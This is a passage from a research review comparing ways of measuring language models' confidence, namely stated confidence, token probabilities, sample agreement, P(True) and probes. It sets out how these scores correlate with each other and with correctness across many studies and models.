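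Llama 2 gave "uncertain" for 19% of the Google questions, so its ρ could not have exceeded 0.68, and the observed value was 0.24. Mistral gave "uncertain" for 48%, so its ρ could not have exceeded 0.87, and the observed value was 0.37. All eight coefficients were less than half their limits, so the two-valued scale explains only part of the weak correlation.

Ni and colleagues also sorted the answers by token confidence, divided them into ten equal groups, and correlated the groups' averages. Six of the eight correlations were between 0.75 and 0.95. For ChatGPT on the Google questions, ρ rose from 0.22 to 0.95. Averaging removes the variation within groups, which is most of the variation in these data. The higher correlations are evidence of a real trend, but the lower ones apply to a system that decides about one answer at a time.

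Mistral's token confidence and stated confidence correlated at 0.37, but little of this agreement comes from a shared link to correctness. Token confidence correlated with correctness at 0.23 and stated confidence at 0.28, which accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.37.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, found a lower average correlation. It tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, including judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and answering general-knowledge questions. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 10, and token confidence was again the probability of the chosen option. Pearson's r between the two across questions averaged 0.135. The average was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, which have had no such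 tuning, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Each coefficient was computed from at most 200 questions, so its standard error is roughly 0.07 or more, but the average over many models and tasks is more precise.

Zhang and colleagues also averaged each score over all the questions in a setting (one combination of model, task and prompt) and correlated the averages. The correlation was r = 0.483 across all settings, 0.261 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Much of the overall correlation therefore reflects the gap between the two kinds of model, since instruction-tuned models tend to have higher averages on both scores. The overall correlation also overstates the agreement on individual questions, where there is hardly any.

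These results also cast doubt on whether agreement consistently improves with model size, despite GPT-4's lead. Larger base models had higher correlations, but among instruction-tuned models the correlation levelled off or fell with size. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to saturation, with the larger tuned models assigning probabilities near 1 to most of their answers. Newer models didn't reliably have higher correlations either. For example, Qwen3's were lower than Qwen2.5's.

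Correlations tended to be higher on easier tasks, though not reliably. The slope was positive for 20 of 29 models, but the estimate over the eight tasks had a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56, which includes zero. One exception was a task about humorous misspellings of names, where accuracy was fairly low but the two scores agreed well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both scores may have tracked how familiar a name looked, even when the model chose the wrong option. If so, the two scores agreed on this task because they shared an error.

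In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) also found little or no correlation between the two scores for Llama 3 70B and Aya 23. When the models rated their confidence token by token, ρ ranged from −0.14 to 0.13. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) found that token probabilities explained under 1% of the variance in the heavily saturated stated confidence scores.

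*Oops, Wait* (2026), by contrast, reports strong positive correlations between a measure based on token probabilities and the confidence that reasoning models stated for each chain of reasoning. But that measure is a gap between token probabilities associated with correct and incorrect reasoning, not the probability of an answer, so the result doesn't directly contradict the others. Coefficients for token confidence itself are not strictly comparable between papers either, because some researchers compute it over the whole chain of reasoning, as *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) documents.

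Suppose a selective-answering system withholds the fifth of its answers with the lowest scores, and that both scores follow normal distributions. If the two scores were unrelated, 20% of the answers withheld under one would also be withheld under the other. This overlap rises to about 26% with a correlation of 0.135, and to about 40% with GPT-4's 0.42. So even in the best case above, switching from one score to the other would change most of the withheld answers.

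### Stated confidence, sample agreement and probes

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with both sample agreement and probes. They set their hypotheses and criteria for passing before running the tests. They used five Qwen2.5 models: instruction-tuned versions with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter base model. Three of the six question tiers tested factual recall (popular subjects, obscure subjects, and SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard short questions), and three tested mathematics (school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition problems). Each of the 30 combinations of model and tier had 500 questions. A human check of 200 answers confirmed 195 of the automatic grades.

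The model stated its confidence in three formats. The first was a whole number from 0 to 100. The second was a choice of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", each converted to a fixed probability. In the third, the model could answer or skip the question, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a skip. If stated confidence reflects one stable quantity, the three formats should rank questions similarly. To pass this test, every pair of formats needed a ρ of at least 0.60.

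| Pair of formats | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

All three correlations fell far short. The negative one had a 95% confidence interval from −0.111 to −0.030, so models were very slightly more likely to pass on questions where they had stated higher confidence. Under this scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Coarse scales and saturation must lower these correlations, but they can't by themselves make a positive relationship negative.

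This instability also limits how well stated confidence can correlate with anything else. If we treat 0.247 as the reliability of the labels, Spearman's attenuation formula caps their correlation with a perfectly reliable score at √0.247, or about 0.50. The pooled correlation of 0.086 with the probe is far below that cap, so the format problem alone doesn't seem to explain it. Ghosh and colleagues also describe stated confidence as nearly uncorrelated with the sampling score, but in their appendix they identify the 0.086 specifically as the correlation with the probe.

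The 0.086 correlation is weak evidence about any single model because it pools scores from different models. Differences in difficulty can inflate a pooled correlation, as they did after calibration, but differences in how models use the scale can lower it. If a small model rates nearly every answer "certain" and a larger, more accurate one reports lower confidence, the pooled correlation can be near zero even when the scores agree moderately within each model.

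Sample agreement and the probes agreed moderately in most combinations. This is less impressive as evidence of the convergence that Campbell and Fiske wanted, because the probes were trained to predict disagreement among samples and so ought to correlate with sample agreement. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled the question "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for that model and tier. The probe learned to predict this label from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Its agreement with sampling would have been a stronger test if they had trained it on correctness, as in the definition of a probe used so far.

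The probes may also have picked up the wording of the question more than any internal signal of confidence. Ghosh and colleagues compared each probe, at the first layer where it became informative, with a classifier that uses only weighted counts of the words in the question. The probe did no better than the word counts in 12 of 24 usable combinations, including 9 of 11 on factual recall. Questions about a certain profession or type of film, for example, might tend to produce scattered answers, and a classifier can learn that without access to the model. Probes did better than this baseline in most of the mathematics combinations, where they also tended to become informative at deeper layers.

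Ghosh and colleagues then compared how useful the scores were on the 842 test questions that had all three scores. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.202.

| Score | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
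| Sample agreement | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score, much like the constant score in the ten-answer example. After calibration, it stayed close to the average accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations it never rose above 0.50. Sample agreement had twice the ECE but also twice the resolution, so it had the best Brier score.

Resolution divided by uncertainty is the share of the variance in correctness that a grouped score explains, and its square root is roughly the score's correlation with correctness. That correlation is about 0.40 for stated confidence, 0.50 for the probe and 0.56 for sample agreement. These figures probably overstate how well the scores rank answers within a tier. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated the scores separately for each model and tier, so a score that only reproduced the average accuracy of each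 combination would still show some resolution across the pooled questions. This may account for much of the 0.032 resolution of stated confidence.

They had also expected disagreements between the scores to fall into recognizable types linked to features of the question. Using a cut-off of 0.5, they found 90 questions with low stated confidence and high sample agreement, and 9 with high stated confidence and low sample agreement. This imbalance comes mostly from the cut-off rather than from underconfident models, because calibrated stated confidence almost never reached 0.5 and so could rarely count as high. All 90 questions came from two combinations of model and tier, and all 9 came from another.

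Without a cut-off, the difference between stated confidence and sample agreement averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. An average near zero is expected because calibration moves both scores towards the same accuracy. The size of the difference was not detectably related to the question's length or to whether the question contained a year, other digits or several names. Some of these features predicted the type of disagreement in the pooled data, but not within any single combination, so they probably indicated only which tier a question came from. Each combination had at most 100 test questions, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

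The study's careful design makes its negative results about prompt formats persuasive for the models it covers, but those models are small and come from one family released in 2024. The comparison on matched questions covers only ten of the 30 combinations. The study also planned to compare base and tuned models but did not, because the base model used essentially two of the five labels. GPT-4's results in Kumar and colleagues' tests are a reason to expect somewhat better agreement between scores in more capable models.

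An earlier paper, *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), applied up to five kinds of method to the same items with eight Falcon and Mistral models of 7 to 47 billion parameters. The items were true and false statements built from Wikipedia facts, and a separate set of questions. The paper measured how well each method separated true statements from false ones, or questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. It reported no correlations between methods, though its data would have allowed a wider comparison.

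Their results still limit what those correlations could be. On the statements, the probe beat average token probability by about 0.3 in area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of discrimination, which runs from 0 to 1. On the questions, the other methods were mostly near or below chance. Two scores that differ this much in quality can't agree very closely. For example, if one correlates with correctness at 0.8 and the other at 0, the correlation between them can't exceed 0.60. The token score for questions was also unusual because it measured how probable the question's wording was, not the answer's.

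Mahaut and colleagues measured how strongly a probe's scores for the same facts correlate across English, French and Polish. Between English and French, ρ was 0.65 to 0.92 depending on the model, and between English and Polish it was 0.35 to 0.87. The two 40-billion-parameter Falcon models had the highest values. Rewording a statement in English barely changed most scores but changed some a lot. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the cross-language correlations are closer to reliabilities than to evidence of convergence, but most are much higher than the correlations between Ghosh and colleagues' three prompt formats.

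### Scores computed from the same samples

Scores computed from the same sampled answers correlate much more strongly. In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) had 14 models grade students' answers to 14 questions in subjects such as chemistry, earth science and essay writing. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were far more capable than those in the studies above. Each model graded each answer five times, with a written rationale in some settings, and Li and colleagues computed 14 uncertainty scores from the five results. The average Pearson correlations between these scores were generally above 0.5 and varied little with the model, question or prompt.

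Four of the scores depend only on how the five grades split. On a scale from 0 to 3 there are just six possible splits, so all four can be worked out in advance:

| Split of five grades | Number of distinct grades | Share outside the commonest grade | Entropy | 1 minus the lead of the commonest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 3–2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
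| 3–1–1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 2–2–1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.0 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.8 |

These scores differ only in how they rank the more complicated splits, so they would almost certainly correlate for any model, whether or not its grades were correct.

The other ten scores compare the text of the five outputs by shared words, by similarity of meaning, or by whether one entails another. They use more of each output than its grade, so their agreement with the first four isn't guaranteed in the same way. But chance variation in the five outputs affects all 14 scores. If a model that usually gives a 2 happens to give other grades in two of the five outputs, every score based on the grades rises, and those based on the text probably rise too.

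Under the earlier assumption about how the true shares are spread, sampling noise would limit the correlation between sample agreement from five samples and sample agreement from five new ones to 5/7, or about 0.71. This limit does not apply to scores computed from the same set of samples, because they share the same noise.

Li and colleagues present the correlations as a way to avoid redundant measures, which is sensible. The correlations are also good evidence that the choice of formula matters less than the choice of what to sample. They don't conflict with the weak correlations found elsewhere, because the study left out stated confidence, token confidence and probes.

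### Coefficients by pair of methods

Two confidence scores correlate most strongly when they share a method or the same samples, and usually weakly otherwise. The clearest exceptions are GPT-4's stated and token confidence, which correlate with each other, and the probes that Ghosh and colleagues trained on sampling results.

| Pair | Study | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated and token | Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4, three versions of GPT-3, two small open models | ρ from −0.14 to 0.47 |
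| Stated and token | Ni and colleagues | Two versions of GPT-3.5, two 7B models | ρ from 0.13 to 0.38 |
| Stated and token | Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models | Average r of 0.135 |
| Stated and probe | Ghosh and colleagues | Five Qwen2.5 models, up to 7B | Pooled ρ of 0.086 |
| Stated and sampling | Ghosh and colleagues | The same five | Near zero |
| Probe and sampling | Ghosh and colleagues | The same five | Moderate |
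| Stated, in different formats | Ghosh and colleagues | The same five | ρ of −0.069, 0.126 and 0.247 |
| Probe, in different languages | Mahaut and colleagues | Falcon and Mistral models, 7B to 47B | ρ from 0.35 to 0.92 |
| Sampling, with different formulas | Li and colleagues | 14 models, including GPT-5 | Average r generally above 0.5 |

There is a little more evidence on how stated confidence correlates with sampling. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy on two question-answering tasks, using five samples per question. The correlation was usually higher for instruction-tuned models than for base versions, and higher on trivia than on questions about a conversation. Trivia answers are short and definite, which probably makes them easier to cluster by meaning.

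The lack of a reported correlation between token confidence and sample agreement is a notable gap, since both depend on the probabilities from which the model draws its answers. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts false answers into four groups by whether the samples agree and whether token confidence is high, and finds that different detection methods miss different groups. This suggests that the two scores can differ on false answers, but the paper doesn't provide a correlation. The data needed to fill such gaps are not hard to collect with open models. For instance, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared stated, token and sampling scores on the same 1,000 questions in each of seven languages.

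Token confidence, P(True), stated confidence, sampling and probes can be compared in ten pairs. No one seems to have published a correlation for any of these pairs on the current frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outside researchers can't compute the correlation for most pairs because they lack the necessary activations or token probabilities.

Anyone with access to the models could correlate stated confidence with sample agreement, because both need only text. A researcher could also estimate P(True) without token probabilities, by asking many times whether an answer is true and counting the replies, and then correlate it with each of those two scores. Measuring the other seven pairs of scores would require the developers' cooperation.

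## How well each score separates right answers from wrong ones

Switching scores changes which answers a system withholds, so it matters which score best separates right answers from wrong ones. Studies from 2022 and 2023 favoured three different scores, partly because the researchers measured different things.

### The first comparisons

Kadavath and colleagues studied P(True) and option probabilities, mostly on models that had not been through RLHF, and their paper is usually cited for finding that these probabilities are well calibrated in large models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model before and after post-training (instruction tuning and RLHF). Option probabilities matched accuracy well before post-training and much less well after it. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues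 (2026) say this result started a controversy that few researchers had studied properly.

If post-training makes token probabilities less reliable, the model's stated confidence might be a better source. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five post-trained models with 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. Most of the models returned no token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by drawing ten answers and counting how many matched. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with what this report calls sample agreement, although later papers cite their work for the claim that stated confidence beats token probabilities.

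On the trivia questions, with one guess per question, they found:

| Model | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated | Area, agreement | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

"Area" is the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, so higher is better. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error for all five models but the larger area for only two. Differences in area don't come only from the scores, because area also depends on how often the model is right, and the two methods can return different answers to the same question. The paper has good evidence that stated confidence was better calibrated, but much weaker evidence that it was better at picking out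 errors.

On TruthfulQA, however, stated confidence had a larger area than agreement for four of the five models, including GPT-4 (0.622 against 0.462). Agreement is probably a poor guide there because models repeat popular misconceptions.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found weaker results for stated confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on arithmetic, common sense, law, ethics and symbolic puzzles. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and accuracy was much lower. Better prompts reduced ECE, but separating right answers from wrong ones remained difficult. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement improved this separation more. No method was consistently best, and all of them did poorly on questions that need professional knowledge. In one comparison, methods with access to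 token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.605 and text-only methods had 0.522, both not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

The two 2023 papers conflict less than they seem to. Tian and colleagues' clearest result is about calibration on short factual answers, while Xiong and colleagues' case for sampling is about discrimination, and many of their questions require reasoning.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

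Müller and colleagues repeated OpenAI's comparison on about twenty open models, using option probabilities on roughly 25,000 multiple-choice questions. They found the same loss of calibration, though its size varied between models. They also describe what they call polarization, in which a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. Some Mistral models were exceptions.

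Results for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral were as polarized as ordinary tuned models. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoning models were less polarized and better calibrated, apparently because they compare several options in their reasoning before choosing one. Size and architecture don't explain the difference, so Müller and colleagues suspect undisclosed differences in training.

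Polarization can raise all the scores without changing their order, which leaves discrimination intact. Terranova and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions across 23 model variants with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For option probabilities and sample agreement, instruction tuning generally improved discrimination but worsened calibration. For stated confidence, it improved calibration, at least partly because tuned models follow the instruction to give a number. On this evidence, the common claim that post-training ruins token probabilities is true only of their calibration.

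In extreme cases, confidence scores hardly vary, which leaves little to rank answers by. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) computed token confidence for the final numeric answers to school mathematics problems. On the GSM8K problem set, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 0.958 and an ECE of 0.042, which is exactly its error rate. ECE matched the error rate to within 0.003 for both Qwen3 models on all three problem sets. This can happen only if the model gives practically every answer a confidence of 1. The ECE is low on GSM8K only because the model answers most of those problems correctly. On a harder version of the problems, with larger numbers, accuracy fell to 0.810 and the ECE rose to 0.190.

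Researchers can recalibrate the scores if they have some answers marked right or wrong. Ma and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to accuracy. As few as 50 marked answers often helped a lot. On the harder problems, the method cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064. It doesn't fix the ranking, because a rising function can't move a wrong answer below a right one that had a lower score. It also transfers badly to other problems and models. A function fitted to Llama on the harder problems raised its ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, and one fitted to Qwen on GSM8K raised Llama's by 0.458.

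### Multiple choice, free text and language

Terranova and colleagues asked the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They compared option probabilities, agreement among ten samples, stated percentages, and hedges such as "I think" or "I'm certain", which they converted to numbers using native speakers' ratings. Option probabilities had the best calibration and discrimination across models. Agreement came second overall and hedges third, while stated percentages had the worst calibration. Some stated percentages were below 25%, even though a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

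Token probabilities lost their advantage when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answer freely. The average token probability had an ECE of 0.537, compared with 0.490 for hedges. Both are too poorly calibrated to use as probabilities, but the reversal is consistent with the fact that token probabilities in free text depend heavily on wording. Xiong and colleagues give the example of "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it.

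Asking for a hedge also made the option probabilities less well calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.11 with the plain prompt and 0.28 when the model gave a hedge along with the option letter.

English had the best results on every measure. Its AUROC was significantly higher than those of French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, and language still predicted calibration after Terranova and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A threshold chosen on English questions may therefore accept more wrong answers in another language.

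### Long worked answers

When a model reasons before answering, a confidence score can use that reasoning or ignore it. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* (ICML 2026) concludes that on mathematics the useful signal comes from the probabilities of the whole reasoning text, not of any single token. Ma and colleagues reach the same conclusion with the same set of methods, but the two abstracts match so closely that they probably describe one study, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

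Ma and colleagues tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found a lower ECE for whole-response scores than for answer-only scores with nearly every model and problem set. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, the average probability over the whole response had an ECE of 0.053, compared with 0.166 for the answer tokens. This seems to be because the final answer follows from the working already written. If the working leads to 42, the model gives "42" a probability close to 1, even if an earlier step was wrong. Average token probability tended to rise over the course of a response when the final answer was right and fall when it was wrong.

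However, some of this good calibration looks like luck. On the harder problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.350, and the ECE of the same whole-response score rose to 0.457. If the score was too high throughout, which is likely, it averaged about 0.81, almost the same as on GSM8K. It matched accuracy on GSM8K because both happened to be near 0.8, not because it reflected how hard the problems were. The length-normalized likelihood, which a few improbable tokens lower more, was better calibrated on the harder problems, but its ECE was still high at 0.320.

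Two methods that need extra passes through the model sometimes did better. P(True) had an ECE of 0.333 on those harder problems. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answer's probabilities change, had an ECE of 0.152 and was the best method on the harder problems for all five models. But Ma and colleagues chose the dropout rate separately for each model and problem set, and users of commercial interfaces can't apply the method.

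The largest comparison on long answers is the second experiment by Müller and colleagues, with 685,000 responses from 12 open models. Each model received 250 questions from each of eight question sets, ranging from school arithmetic to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For multiple choice, the model judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect. Each model gave ten responses to every prompt, so only 2,000 questions produced 57,500 responses per model.

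One study compared stated confidence, P(True), sample agreement and claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning. Only sample agreement reliably tracked accuracy. Stated confidences clustered on a few high numbers and had no meaningful relation to correctness in any instruction-tuned model. Stated confidence did better in reasoning models, especially gpt-oss on the hardest sets. P(True) was close to 1 for most answers in several models. Claim-conditioned probability multiplies together one value per token, so it fell to nearly 0 on long responses.

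The ranking agrees with Ghosh and colleagues' result on small Qwen models, where sample agreement had the highest resolution. But the design probably overstates how well sample agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, because Müller and colleagues scored every response, including those in the minority. Suppose ten samples on a yes-or-no question always split seven to three, and the majority is right 70% of the time. Each response's score then equals its chance of being right, 0.7 in the majority and 0.3 in the minority, so the scores are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.67. But a real system would show only the majority answer, which scores 0.7 on every question, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

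### Different kinds of error

All the studies above mark answers right or wrong against a key. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the ranking of methods depends on the kind of error. It tests 46 methods on four tasks: short factual answers, long factual texts, questions about things that don't exist, and responses based on a supplied document. In the last task, a statement counted as a hallucination if the document didn't support it, even if it was true. The models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, because the human labels for the document task exist only for responses from a few older models.

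Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings of the methods agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. When the model stayed the same and the task changed, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, τ was 0.71 for long texts and 0.66 for short answers, but about 0.3 for the other two tasks. A reader can therefore predict almost nothing about how a method will do on document summaries from its success on trivia.

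On the document task, response length predicted Llama 2 13B's hallucinations better than any of the 46 methods did. Length had an AUROC of 0.75, and the closest method, a score based on the model's attention weights, reached 0.69. Longer responses contain more statements that could be wrong, and hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Among responses of similar length, token count barely predicted hallucination (AUROC 0.54 to 0.57). Any score that rises or falls with length can therefore look like a measure of confidence on such data, and the attention score did correlate with length (0.61).

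Agnimo and colleagues found claim-conditioned probability to be among the most dependable methods, although it failed on Müller and colleagues' long answers. The results probably differ in part because Agnimo and colleagues measured ranking rather than calibration.

### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, scored only the majority answer, as a real system would. For an assignment in a graduate computer science course, 53 participants each ran two versions of a setup on the same questions. They took 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, which gave 265,000 samples on 394 questions in total. The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

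Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and question set, Spearman's ρ between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. All 12 values were significantly above zero. Because correctness has only two values, ρ understates how well agreement ranks the answers. Ignoring ties, the corresponding AUROC is

AUROC = ½ + ρ / (2 · √(3p(1 − p)))

where p is the share of majority answers that are right. The lowest correlation, for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, corresponds to about 0.62, and the highest, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME, to about 0.87. Ties make the true values somewhat lower.

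The GPQA results show what happens if a system trusts any answer with at least 80% agreement:

| Model and prompt | Answers that pass | Wrong among those that pass | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct answer | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 62% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 59% | 28% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77% | 48% | 52% |

For GPT-4.1, 48% of the answers that passed the threshold were wrong (95% interval: 40% to 56%). The threshold withheld nearly a quarter of the answers but reduced the error rate by only four percentage points. The model was no more accurate than mini, but it gave the same answer more often. Its agreement averaged 0.89 and its accuracy was 0.48. The difference, 0.41, is its ECE.

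More samples would not have fixed this. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran them, although only two or three participants ran each question on average. Some of the consistency also came from the option letters rather than the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both versions of the model chose option D too rarely, regardless of where the right answer was.

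The 48% figure has several limits. Ding tested GPT-4.1 only on direct answers, without written reasoning. The model dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model. A minority of the GPQA questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which makes some right answers look like confident errors. The participants also wrote their own prompts and didn't record which version of each model they used. Ding reran 48 questions with fixed versions and found the same excess of agreement, though the gap in ρ (0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini) was too small to be significant.

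A small check on newer Claude models gave similar results. With ten samples on each of 48 GPQA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of such answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them, nearly twice as many as expected by chance. Checking an answer with a second company's model is therefore less reliable than it seems.

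Ding also compared agreement with two other scores, using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement correlated with correctness at ρ = 0.31, stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. The three confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and stated confidence was available for only 39 of the questions, so these results don't establish a ranking. They do suggest that these questions are difficult for every method, not only agreement.

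### Stated confidence on trivia

Against all this stands a strikingly good result for stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model answered with a confidence, then judged its answer in a second call, and then answered the question three more times. They call the second score P(True), but the model wrote it as a number, so it is really a stated confidence given afterwards. The AUROCs were:

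| Score | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

After a manual check, 99 questions remained, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight. Each of DeepSeek's errors therefore accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, and moving one error from the lowest score to the highest would lower the AUROC by 0.11. The values above 0.9 show that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on these questions, but with so few errors they don't show which of the two stated scores is better.

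Automatic matching marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers as wrong, but a manual check found that four of these were right and only worded differently from the key. Such errors matter because a right answer given with high confidence looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked wrong, so any wrong answers that the matching had accepted would have stayed in the data as right ones.

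Agreement scored low partly because three extra samples allow only four possible values, which makes ties common. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three samples agreed with the wrong answer. A right answer can at best tie with such an error, so the AUROC could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or 0.78. The observed value was 0.765. Using ten or fifty samples would probably break some of those ties. For Sonnet, all three samples agreed with the wrong answer in two of eight errors, which limits the AUROC to 0.875, so ties explain less of Sonnet's result.

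Trivia is also a favourable test because it mixes widely known facts with obscure ones, and a model can do well by telling them apart. GPQA contains only hard questions. In a harder test, Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 short claims about people, each with a confidence. Average confidence was 0.919 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.830 for claims that it contradicted. The AUROC was 0.884, but Wikipedia contradicted only five claims.

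### Which score leads under which conditions

No score leads everywhere, but the winners follow a pattern:

| Conditions | Leading score | Main evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice with direct answers, open models | Option probability | Terranova and colleagues | Models up to 32 billion parameters |
| Short factual answers, recent models | Stated confidence | Meyer and colleagues | Eight or nine errors per model |
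| Long worked answers in science and mathematics | Sample agreement | Müller and colleagues | Minority answers counted |
| Mathematics, with only one response available | Token confidence over the whole response | Ma and colleagues | Small models; calibration more than ranking |
| Graduate-level multiple choice | None clearly | Ding | 50 questions in the direct comparison |
| Responses based on a supplied document | Depends on the model; length can win | Agnimo and colleagues | Three old models |

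A plausible explanation for much of this is that models make two kinds of mistake. Slips in a long calculation tend to differ between samples, which lowers agreement, while a false belief recurs in every sample. Agreement should then predict correctness well on mathematics and badly on misconceptions, which fits both the TruthfulQA results and the repeated errors on trivia. It also fits Ding's data, where agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt, and where confident errors on AIME often differed between samples. But AIME also has a thousand possible answers, so samples rarely agree by chance or because of a preference for one letter, and nobody has yet separated this effect from that of the kind of mistake.

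For all the scores, accuracy falls much faster than confidence as questions get harder, so a threshold set on easy questions lets through too many errors on hard ones. Post-training matters most for developers who want to treat a token probability as the chance that an answer is correct. They will need answers from their own model and task, marked right or wrong, to recalibrate it. Developers who only want to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human can often rank the answers by the uncorrected probability.

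The newest closed models in these comparisons are Claude Sonnet 5, tested on 99 questions, and Claude Opus 4.7, tested on 48. None of the comparisons includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. There is also little data on reasoning models. Most of the evidence against stated confidence comes from older instruction-tuned models, and the gpt-oss results suggest that it may work considerably better in reasoning models.

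## What changes when only the measurement procedure changes

Most of the comparisons so far changed several things at once. Kumar et al. and Ni et al., for example, used different models, questions and prompts, any of which could explain why their results differ. A cleaner test keeps the model and its answers fixed and changes only the method of measuring confidence.

### The same answers in three contexts

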